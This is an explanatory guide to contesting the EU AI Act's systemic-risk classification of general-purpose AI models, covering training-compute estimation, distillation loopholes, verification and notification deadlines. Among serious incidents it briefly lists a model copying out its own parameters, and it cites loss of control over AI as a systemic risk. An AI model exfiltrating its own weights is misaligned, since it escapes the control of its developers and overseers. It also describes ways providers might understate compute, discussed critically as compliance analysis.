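# Contesting the systemic-risk classification of a general-purpose AI model under the EU AI Act

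## What the systemic-risk classification is and what follows from it

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its provisions concern AI systems, which are finished products such as a hiring tool or a chatbot, and depend on what the system is for. Chapter V concerns the models underlying those products and applies however the models are later used. Under that chapter, every provider of a general-purpose AI model has documentation and copyright compliance duties. The Act classifies the most advanced models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and places heavier duties on their providers.

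A model usually enters the systemic-risk class because its provider used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. The provider must then notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and may argue in the same filing that its model is an exception.

### The terms

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model is one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Because "significant generality" sets no clear threshold, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb that a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it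 can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. Some models meet this test without being general-purpose, and others are general-purpose without meeting it. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is too narrow to be general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 operations. Since only general-purpose models can be classified as having systemic risk, the provider of a model that only forecasts weather or plays chess has no classification to contest, however much computation it used.

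The provider is the person, company, public authority or other body that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark (Article 3(3)). This applies whether or not the provider charges for the model, and wherever the provider is located. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, for example as a download, through a programming interface or through a chatbot on a website. The Commission's Guidelines interpret this to include purely internal use if the internal process is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute.

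A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores as a string of digits and an exponent. The Act counts the total number of these steps, not how many a machine performs per second. This total, called cumulative training compute, covers pre-training, fine-tuning and some generation of synthetic data. Ten to the twenty-fifth is ten million billion billion. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would need about twelve days. The European Commission's *General FAQ* cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training at this scale cost tens of millions of euros.

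High-impact capabilities are "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models" (Article 3(64)). This definition compares a model with the leading ones instead of specifying tasks it must be able to perform, so the threshold rises as the leading models improve. That will matter a good deal when a provider and the Commission disagree about which models are the most advanced.

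Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the companies that build on the model and on one another's products. The European Commission's August 2026 notice, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, includes among these risks chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, offensive cyber operations and harmful manipulation.

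Much of the contest procedure depends on the link between the last two definitions. If systemic risk is by definition specific to high-impact capabilities, a provider that shows its model lacks those capabilities has also shown that the model presents no systemic risk.

### Two routes into the class

The European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces the rule as it stood on 27 July 2026. Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with appropriate technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. Under Article 51(1)(b), it is also classified this way if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

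In practice, the capability route relies on training compute, though it could in principle use test results, because the only number in Article 51(2) is a compute threshold. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can change that threshold, or add benchmarks and indicators, by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The July 2026 text keeps the original threshold and includes no benchmark. A model trained with less compute also belongs in the class if it has high-impact capabilities, but these cannot be presumed.

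This route requires no official decision. According to the Guidelines, the model is in the systemic-risk class, and its provider must meet the extra duties, from the moment the condition is met.

Designation, by contrast, requires a decision by the Commission, which can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises on enforcement. The Commission applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. According to a later version of the Commission's questions and answers, these include evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users, its scalability and its access to tools. The duties begin when the provider learns of the decision. If a provider should have notified the Commission of a model but did not, the Commission may also designate that model, and the duties then date back to when the model first met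 the capability condition.

The designation route is hard to reconcile with the definition of systemic risk. If that risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, then read literally, a model without them presents no systemic risk, even if it reaches hundreds of millions of people. The Commission takes a broader view in its *General FAQ*, which describes models below the state of the art as possible sources of systemic risk through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding" (scaffolding is the software that connects a model to tools and lets it act in steps). The legislators probably intended the broader view, since Article 51(1)(b) would otherwise have little effect, but a provider designated for reach alone could contest the designation based on the wording of the definition.

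### What the presumption does

A presumption lets a decision-maker treat one fact as established once another is proved. For example, many legal systems presume that a person who has been missing for a set number of years is dead, so the family only has to prove the absence. The presumption is rebuttable, meaning that it falls if there is proof to the contrary, such as the person returning alive.

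Article 51(2) works in the same way. Once the amount of compute is proved, the model is presumed to match or exceed the most advanced models. The provider knows the amount of compute better than anyone and must report it. Without the presumption, the Commission would have to test every large model and compare it with its rivals, perhaps before training had finished. Instead, the provider has to produce the evidence, and if that evidence leaves the question open, the model stays in the class.

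A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP is not presumed to be free of systemic risk. Exceeding that threshold also does not amount to a finding that the model is dangerous. Compute stands in for capability because providers can estimate it early and fairly easily, but the Guidelines describe it as "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

### What classification adds for the provider

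*Article 55* imposes four duties that apply only to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, release or use. It must also track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

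These duties are ongoing. The Commission interprets a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, the main training run that builds its general abilities, and including everything the same provider later does to the model. Risk assessment therefore starts well before there is a product and continues after release. Serious incidents include major security breaches, such as someone stealing the model's parameters or the model itself copying them out.

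Classification also removes two exemptions for providers of free and open-source models. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for providers of general-purpose models, and the first exemption covers the two that concern documentation. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and must publish its weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and information on its architecture and use. Article 54 has a parallel exemption from the requirement that non-EU providers appoint a representative in the EU.

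| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, open source | Model with systemic risk, open source or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, on request (Article 53(1)(a)) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model (Article 53(1)(b)) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy (Article 53(1)(c)) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content (Article 53(1)(d)) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
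| EU representative, for non-EU providers (Article 54) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity (Article 55) | No | No | Yes |

Losing the paperwork exemption is probably the smaller part of the burden for providers of open models. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and the provider cannot recall them. The *General FAQ* therefore warns that providers of open models with systemic risk may need to assess and mitigate those risks before release.

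A provider can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drew up and delivered in July 2025. It may instead use other adequate means, but should expect more questions. Fines for breaches can reach 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Who decides, and since when

The Commission alone enforces Chapter V, through its AI Office. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the Office's authority over general-purpose models as "sole", so a provider cannot seek a different classification from a national regulator.

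The Guidelines are the closest thing to a manual for the procedure, but they do not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Guidelines acknowledge. They set out the interpretation on which the Commission will base its enforcement. A provider that departs from them does not break the law by doing so, but it should expect the Commission to start from the opposite position and be ready to defend its own reading from the text of the Act. Anyone using the version of 18 July 2025 should also check its internal cross-references, because several are off by three. For example, the text places the one-third threshold for modifiers in paragraph 60, but it is in paragraph 63.

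The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, as has the Commission's power to take decisions under Article 52, including decisions to accept or reject a provider's arguments. Its powers to demand information, evaluate models, require corrective measures and impose fines followed on 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. The Commission treats everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run as the same model, so a later update to one of these earlier models appears to keep the 2027 deadline, while a model from a new pre-training run does not.

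Enforcement has begun, so far with requests for information. The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for when dialogue is not enough. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers in the systemic-risk class received additional questions on Article 55.

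The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) leaves the dates for those models unchanged and does not amend Articles 51 to 55. The Omnibus entered into force three days after its publication on 24 July, as the law firm Cuatrecasas noted in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Commission's consolidated text flags every passage that the Omnibus altered, and neither Article 51 nor the European Commission's *Article 52* page carries a flag. The Omnibus did remove the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity by implementing act, so paragraph 99 of the Guidelines, which still describes that power, is out of date.

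### The procedure from estimate to decision

1. Before the large pre-training run, the provider estimates the model's cumulative training compute. If the estimate falls short of the threshold, the provider keeps monitoring the figure during training and afterwards.
2. Once the model crosses 10^25 FLOP, or the provider knows that it will, the provider notifies the Commission without delay and within two weeks at most.
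3. A provider that wants to contest the classification presents its arguments with that notification. It has to show that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks.
4. The Commission assesses the arguments. If it intends to reject them, it first sends the provider a draft decision, and the provider may respond and may see the file. The systemic-risk duties continue in the meantime.
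5. The Commission gives a reasoned decision. Rejection confirms the model's place in the class. Acceptance takes the model out from the moment the provider learns of it, and obliges the provider to notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can instead ask for a reassessment, no earlier than six months after the designation. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation.

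## Estimating whether a model meets the compute threshold

If a provider's estimate of cumulative training compute is clearly below the threshold, the provider has no presumption to contest, so the estimate comes before any argument about the model. For a model near the threshold, the result can depend on seemingly minor details, such as whether the provider has published some of its synthetic training text or how heavily it used its chips.

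### What counts as training compute

Article 51(2) refers only to the cumulative amount of computation used for a model's training. Recital 111 gives more detail. The text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* page covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a model). Recitals form the Act's preamble, and courts use them to interpret the articles, but they impose no duties of their own.

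In the annex to its Guidelines, the European Commission sets a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any compute that directly updates its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The annex gives examples instead of a complete list because training methods change quickly.

| Activity | Counted? | The Commission's reason or condition |
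|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | They directly update the parameters |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible | Yes | Includes samples the provider discards |
| Training weights that the provider merges, averages or starts from | Yes | They become part of the new model |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
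| Evaluations and red-teaming (adversarial testing) | No | They only diagnose |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No | None given |
| Training reward models and value functions | No | None given |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | No | None given |

A reward model scores the main model's answers during training, and a value function predicts those scores. Activations are intermediate results, and developers sometimes recompute them instead of storing them.

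If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, but if it abandons a synthetic-data experiment altogether, it counts none of that experiment's compute. The two cases can look alike in a compute log, so the provider should record each job's purpose when it runs the job.

The exclusions for parent and reward models cover only the compute used to train them. If a parent model generates private training data for its successor, the compute used to do so counts as synthetic data generation. The annex does not address the compute used to run a reward model, but this compute probably counts under the general rule because the reward model's scores affect the parameter updates.

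Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. The model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The annex does not mention these attempts, but they are privately generated data, so on the most natural reading the provider counts the compute used to generate all of them, including the failures. Generating them can take far more compute than updating the parameters. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing itself. It used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only 10^11 to train on it. Go is an extreme case, but the provider of a reasoning model could badly understate its total compute by counting only parameter updates.

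There is also some doubt about whether training after release counts toward the threshold. The recital refers only to compute used before deployment, whereas the Commission expects providers to monitor compute throughout the model's lifecycle. A provider whose later updates push the model over the threshold could cite the recital to argue that the compute used for those updates does not count. The Commission would probably answer that each updated version was trained before it was deployed.

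Providers near the 10^23 FLOP threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose need to calculate a second total. For this threshold, the Commission counts only compute that directly updates parameters, which excludes synthetic data generation.

### The two formulas

The Commission accepts any method that is accurate enough and describes two. The hardware-based approach starts from the chips:

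C = N · L · H · U

- C is the training compute in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs).
- L is the time they ran, in seconds.
- H is the peak theoretical performance of one chip, in FLOP per second.
- U is the average utilisation, meaning the share of that peak the chips achieved.

If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results. If it uses several types of chip, H is the average across types, weighted by the number of chips of each type.

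Utilisation is usually the hardest of these to estimate in advance. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. The figure should exclude the recomputation of activations, which the chips perform but the Commission does not count.

Peak performance is easier to look up but easy to get wrong, because it depends on the number format. An Nvidia H100 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations a second (989 TFLOP/s) in a 16-bit format and at about twice that in an 8-bit format. The Commission counts operations equally, whatever their precision. A provider that trains in 8-bit, measures utilisation against the 8-bit peak and enters the 16-bit peak for H would report about half the true compute.

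The architecture-based approach multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. For many language models this comes to:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction for each token, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass calculates how to adjust the parameters and takes about four more operations per parameter. Generating text requires only forward passes, so it uses about two operations per parameter for each token.

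D counts repeated tokens each time the model trains on them. In one of the European Commission's examples, a model makes 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, so D is about 10 trillion.

The formula applies to dense transformers. The transformer is the standard design for language models, and a dense one uses every parameter to process every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and Erben and colleagues count only those. The difference can decide the classification. For a model with 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for any token, and 15 trillion training tokens, the correct figure is 3.6×10^24 FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give 3.6×10^25.

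Very long inputs also add operations that the formula omits. According to a footnote in the Guidelines, the formula is safe to use for any model whose parameter count is well above a twelfth of its input length in tokens. Practically every language model meets this condition, so it doesn't help identify models for which the formula is inaccurate. The footnote appears to be a mistake, because the scaling-law paper that the Commission cites applies the test to the model's width, which is a far smaller number. The omitted operations usually make little difference to the total. About 5% of the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used very long texts, and Erben and colleagues obtained 3.8×10^25 FLOP with the simple formula and 4.06×10^25 with a detailed calculation.

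### A borderline case

In this example, a provider trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Some of those tokens come from an earlier model of the same size, which the provider used to generate 2 trillion tokens. The provider publishes none of the generated tokens and includes only the best in the 15 trillion. After pre-training, it fine-tunes the model and applies reinforcement learning.

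| Component | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^11 × 1.5×10^13 | 9.0×10^24 |
| Synthetic data | 2 × 10^11 × 2×10^12 | 0.4×10^24 |
| Post-training | The provider's own plan | 0.9×10^24 |
| Total | | 1.03×10^25 |

Pre-training alone would have left the model below the threshold. The post-training figure, a tenth of pre-training compute, is plausible. Erben and colleagues estimate about 1% for the supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, while DeepSeek devoted roughly 20% of the compute budget for its reasoning model R1 to post-training.

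The provider can check its total against the cluster's logs. At 40% utilisation, 8,192 H100 chips perform about 3.24×10^18 operations a second, so 1.03×10^25 operations should take about 37 days. If the logs record 50 days of work on the counted activities, either utilisation was below 40% or the first calculation left something out.

The check is only as accurate as the utilisation figure. At 35% utilisation, the same 37 days come to 9.1×10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

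### When the error margin includes the threshold

The European Commission asks for an estimate of training compute that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate within 30% of the reported figure. It allows this margin because providers often have to estimate before training is complete. Providers must document their method, assumptions and the uncertainty.

For the model above, the margin runs from 7.2×10^24 to 1.34×10^25 FLOP, so the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. The same is true for any estimate between about 7.7×10^24 and 1.43×10^25 FLOP.

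The margin sets how accurate the estimate must be, and a provider cannot deduct it from the estimate. Under the Guidelines, the provider compares the estimated value itself with the threshold, so a provider whose best estimate is 1.03×10^25 should notify, even though the true figure may be lower. The notification gives the amount to two significant figures, in this case 1.0×10^25, but this rounding does not put the model below the threshold, because Article 51(2) applies when the amount of computation is greater than 10^25.

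An estimate somewhat below the threshold is harder to act on. The Guidelines require only monitoring in that case, but they also call for notification once a provider can reasonably foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. A provider that expects to use 9.5×10^24 FLOP and has not yet counted reinforcement learning can probably foresee this. If its estimate already includes everything, it can defend not notifying, as long as it has calculated the figure both ways and kept the logs. It should also replace assumed utilisation with measured utilisation as soon as training starts, which may narrow the range enough to show whether the model will meet the threshold.

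In doubtful cases, notifying is usually safer, because an unnecessary notification creates some paperwork, while wrongly failing to notify can lead to designation and a fine. The Commission is also more likely to discover such a failure now that its enforcement powers apply. It can evaluate models even before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

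A provider can also plan to train the model on less data. In the example, dropping one trillion of the 15 trillion tokens would bring the total down to 9.7×10^24 FLOP. This is legitimate because the model really would be trained less. But it would leave only 3×10^23 FLOP below the threshold for any later work on the model, a third of what the provider used for the original post-training.

A more questionable way to lower the total is to publish the synthetic data. Compute used to generate publicly accessible data does not count, so on the wording of the annex the total would fall to 9.9×10^24 FLOP without any change to the model. The Commission excludes this compute because nobody can reliably tell such data from other public data. That reason does not apply to a provider that generated the data itself and knows how much compute it used. The Commission might well reject the lower figure,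 so relying on this route without first asking the AI Office would be risky.

### The distillation gap

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger parent, either its finished answers or the probabilities it gives to each possible next token. Either way, the student can reach a given level of performance with less compute than it would need to learn from ordinary text. Since the Commission excludes the compute used to train the parent, a strong student can have a low compute total.

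Suppose a provider trains a parent model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, which takes 9.0×10^25 FLOP. The parent then generates 2 trillion tokens of private training data, which takes 2.0×10^24 FLOP. A student model with 20 billion parameters is trained on those tokens and 8 trillion others, which takes 1.2×10^24 FLOP. The student's cumulative training compute is 3.2×10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold. If the parent's training also counted, the total would be more than nine times the threshold.

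*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) presents data in which the best distilled models match ordinary ones while using 60% less compute. If that held at a larger scale, a distilled model just below 10^25 FLOP would perform like an ordinary model trained with 2.5×10^25 FLOP. The paper also cites MiniMA, which was distilled from a version of Llama 2 with 50 times less compute. These are small models from 2023, so the ratios are a poor guide to what leading developers can achieve now. Still, even the smaller saving of 60% would bring many models below the threshold.

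Practical difficulty probably explains part of the exclusion. Developers often train on the outputs of other companies' models without knowing how much compute those models used. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a dataset that draws on 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. But this difficulty does not justify excluding the provider's own parent model, whose compute the provider knows.

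The gap is narrower than the exclusion suggests. If the student starts from some of the parent's weights and not just its outputs, the rule on pre-existing weights applies and the parent's compute counts. The European Commission also lists distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart, which is why it treats everything built on one large pre-training run as the same model. A student that a provider distils from its own systemic-risk model may therefore be a further stage of that model. The Guidelines do not reconcile this with the exclusion of the parent's compute. The provider has a stronger case that the student is a separate model if the student had its own large pre-training run, which the provider should be able to document. Even then, the Commission could designate the student based on its capabilities.

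### How the Joint Research Centre's experts would count

The study by Erben and colleagues is useful mainly for its test of whether to count techniques that the annex does not mention. It appeared after the Guidelines and does not represent the Commission's position. Under the test, a provider would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Self-play and reinforcement learning meet the second condition, but generating a reusable dataset does not, because another developer could train a different model on it.

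The experts would therefore leave out most synthetic data, public or not, though they acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the things to count. They would also count less compute when a provider combines existing models into a mixture of experts. For ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each, they would count only the highest figure, 10^25, while the Guidelines include the compute behind all the combined weights, which gives 10^26. The experts admit that their approach could let a provider hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. On both points a provider should follow the Guidelines, because the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

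The study's second rule, dual reporting, would require providers to submit both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate, and the authority would compare the average with the threshold. The study's main text uses the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two figures), while its annex recommends the harmonic mean. The choice between them rarely matters, but averaging the estimates can take a model below the threshold. If the provider in the borderline case had estimates of 1.03×10^25 and 9.1×10^24, either mean would be about 9.7×10^24, and the presumption would not apply.

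Across 23 models, the experts found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which exceeds the Commission's 30% margin. Two providers could therefore honestly report quite different figures for identical models. The Guidelines require only one estimate, but a provider near the threshold would be wise to prepare one with each method.

The third rule would excuse providers from tracking minor operations in detail if together they make up less than 20% of the total, unless the authority asks for them. In the borderline case, synthetic data and post-training make up about 13%, and without them the total is 9.0×10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a similar exemption for US rules, which would count fine-tuning only above 15% of the original training compute because, they argued, smaller amounts rarely create new general capabilities. Reinforcement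 learning for reasoning has weakened that argument. The Commission adopted neither exemption, so small amounts count under the Guidelines.

### Checking a declared figure

The Commission relies largely on what providers report. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU nor the other jurisdictions it covers have an independent technical way to confirm declared compute or detect whether a developer has used distillation to avoid a threshold.

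Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator compare the provider's two estimates with each other and with a third, which it could derive from the energy used in training. Providers already have to document energy consumption. The experts would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. This test would catch gross falsification, but not a provider that declares 9×10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.5×10^25. It also relies on inputs that come mostly from the provider.

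Cloud companies could offer more independent evidence because they already record their customers' chip use for billing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes, for US export controls, that cloud companies calculate each customer's compute with the same hardware formula and report it twice a year. The EU would find this harder to impose, since about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and a developer could split its training between several companies or use its own chips. Erben and colleagues consider a voluntary version, in which a provider asks its cloud company for the records and submits them as proof. These records are probably the most convincing evidence available to a provider just below the threshold.

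The regulator could also look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. However, a properly declared distilled model would also stand out, so a high score is a reason to ask questions but does not by itself prove a false declaration. Employees are likely to be a better source of evidence when a provider has falsified all its figures consistently. EU whistleblower law already protects people who report breaches of the Act.

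Finding undeclared training runs is a separate problem, and one proposed solution is a register of large computing clusters. The US adopted a reporting rule of this kind in Executive Order 14110, since revoked, for clusters with a peak of more than 10^20 FLOP per second. The cluster in the borderline case peaks at about 8×10^18 FLOP per second, far below that reporting threshold, but it can take a model past the EU threshold in 37 days.

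Electricity meters may eventually help. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for the regular rhythm of training steps in a facility's power use. In simulations, this method detected at least 96% of unconcealed training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best of eight concealment methods hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but monitoring for a full day still caught at least 87% of runs concealed this way. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) measured the current drawn by a real GPU and flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training. The method failed without warning when the operator had secretly run training during the initial recording of permitted work.

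Neither method measures FLOP. A meter could show that a cluster had been training for 37 days, but the regulator would still need the utilisation figure to estimate FLOP. In the borderline case, the presumption applies at 40% utilisation but not at 35%.

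## Notifying the Commission

Once a provider knows that its model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, it has at most two weeks to notify the Commission. A provider that wants to contest the classification must present its arguments with the notification, often before training has begun.

Recital 112, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, explains why providers must notify the Commission quickly. Early notice lets the AI Office see which models are coming and start working with their providers. It matters most for open-source models, which the provider cannot recall after release.

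### What starts the two-week clock

Under Article 52(1), the provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the condition for high-impact capabilities is met or "it becomes known that it will be met". In practice, a model meets the condition when its training compute passes the threshold. Developers nearly always know this will happen before it does, because they plan large training runs and reserve the chips in advance.

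A provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and within two weeks at the latest. If it has its estimate written up on the first day but files on the fourteenth, it has arguably not met the first requirement.

Under the European Commission's Guidelines, the notification period runs from the estimate made before the large pre-training run or, if that estimate is below the threshold, from whatever later monitoring shows. The Guidelines require notification once the model is "reasonably likely" to cross the threshold, a standard that is easier to meet than the Act's own wording. "Known that it will be met" suggests near certainty, whereas an event can be reasonably likely at odds not much better than even. A provider accused of notifying late could argue that the Commission has lowered the standard without authority, since only the Act binds providers. But no court has ruled on the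 point, and a provider that does not intend to contest the classification loses little by filing early.

Article 52(1) also does not specify whose knowledge counts. If engineers forecast a total of 1.2×10^25 FLOP and management has not read the forecast, the AI Office will probably conclude that the company knew.

A company that modifies someone else's systemic-risk model must also notify if it becomes the provider under the one-third rule. If it does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

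According to two footnotes in the Guidelines, a provider currently has to notify only in these cases. This is narrower than Article 52(1), which covers any model with high-impact capabilities, including one trained with less compute. The provider of a very capable distilled model below the threshold can therefore point to the Guidelines if the Commission asks why it did not notify, although the Commission could still designate the model.

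It is not entirely clear when the two weeks start. Article 12 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) starts time limits under the AI Act on the working day after the event, so a provider that learned of the crossing on a Friday would count from Monday. But Article 1 limits the regulation to model evaluations and fines, so it may not apply to notifications. A provider that files within fourteen calendar days of the event is on time either way.

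### When developers know

Erben and colleagues tried to work out when a developer can be sure that a model will cross the threshold. They had little public information and relied partly on the economic argument that companies plan carefully before spending this much money. They divided development into six stages.

| Stage | Typical timing | What the developer knows about compute |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | The maximum available and a rough model size |
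| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | A rough parameter count and the amount of data |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | An estimate based on smaller test runs |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | The final configuration, with high confidence |
| Start of training | Day 0 | Measured use of the chips |
| End of training | 2 to 6 months after the start | The final figure |

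They conclude that developers typically know roughly one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that they will have to notify the Commission, and recommend that notification be triggered when resources are committed. Providers have two weeks to file, so one that knows three weeks ahead would notify at least a week before training starts, while one that knows only a week ahead could notify as late as a week into the run.

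These timings suit a model near the threshold better than a very large one. A company planning a run of 2×10^26 FLOP would exceed the threshold even if its estimate were ten times too high, so it may well know during infrastructure planning, up to a year ahead, that the model will qualify. Read literally, Article 52(1) would start the notification period then. The Guidelines tie the estimate to the start of pre-training and set no earliest date, so a provider in this position should at least not wait for the final configuration before notifying.

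The experts also propose notifying in stages. The provider would file a first notice once it had settled how much compute to allocate, which they put at three to four weeks before training. That is slightly earlier than when, by their own estimate, developers typically know. The provider would send a more detailed submission when training ended and another when the model was final. The Commission did not adopt the proposal in its Guidelines, which provide for one notification and a further one only if the facts behind an acceptance change.

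The experts doubt that these stages will stay distinct. Some developers may move to continuous training, in which compute builds up over a long period without a clear start or end. Others may put far more compute into post-training an existing model. Post-training needs no new architecture and perhaps fewer experiments, so less time passes between the decision to train and the model crossing the compute threshold.

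### A planned run and an unplanned crossing

The borderline model from the previous section would take an estimated 1.03×10^25 FLOP to train, including 0.9×10^24 for post-training. If pre-training starts on 1 March 2027, the dates might be as follows.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January | Scaling experiments suggest a total of about 10^25 FLOP, give or take a third | The clock may already have started |
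| 15 February | Management approves the run and reserves the chips; the estimate is 1.03×10^25 | The clock has certainly started |
| 1 March | Pre-training starts | Last day to notify, counting from 15 February |
| 2 April | Pre-training ends, with the total at 9.4×10^24 | The model is still below the threshold |
| 19 April | Post-training takes the total past 10^25 | The model enters the systemic-risk class |

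It is debatable whether the deadline runs from the January date. An estimate centred on the threshold gives roughly even odds of crossing it, and the AI Office could call that reasonably likely. The deadline would then have been 1 February. The provider could answer that it did not yet know whether it would go ahead with the run. A cautious provider would file by 1 February anyway. A provider that waited until it crossed the threshold and then took two weeks would file on 3 May, nine weeks after even the later deadline.

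In the second example, a provider with the same cluster plans a smaller model, with 7.4×10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 0.6×10^24 for post-training.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Pre-training starts; the estimate is 8.0×10^24 FLOP | No notification; the provider monitors compute |
| 31 May | Planned post-training ends, but test scores are still rising | No notification |
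| 14 June | Management approves another 2.5×10^24 of reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.05×10^25 | The clock starts |
| 21 June | The extra training starts | None |
| 28 June | The two weeks end | Last day to notify |
| 5 July | The total passes 10^25 | The model enters the systemic-risk class |

The deadline for notifying the Commission still falls a week before the model crosses the threshold, even though nobody planned the crossing in March. The provider would get no extra time if the model were already on sale.

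Letting reinforcement learning continue from day to day without a formal decision is riskier. The run was adding about 1.4×10^23 FLOP a day with no end date, so anyone reading the logs could have predicted the crossing at least a week before it appeared in them on 5 July, even though the provider might say it learned of the crossing only then. A simple safeguard is an internal limit, for example 8×10^24 FLOP, beyond which nobody may extend training without a new estimate.

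### What to file and how

Article 52(1) requires the information necessary to demonstrate that the model meets the condition. According to the European Commission's Guidelines, this should include in particular:

- the estimated amount of compute that triggered the notification, in FLOP and to two significant figures, such as 2.3×10^25
- a description of the method behind the estimate, including any approximations where precise information was not available.

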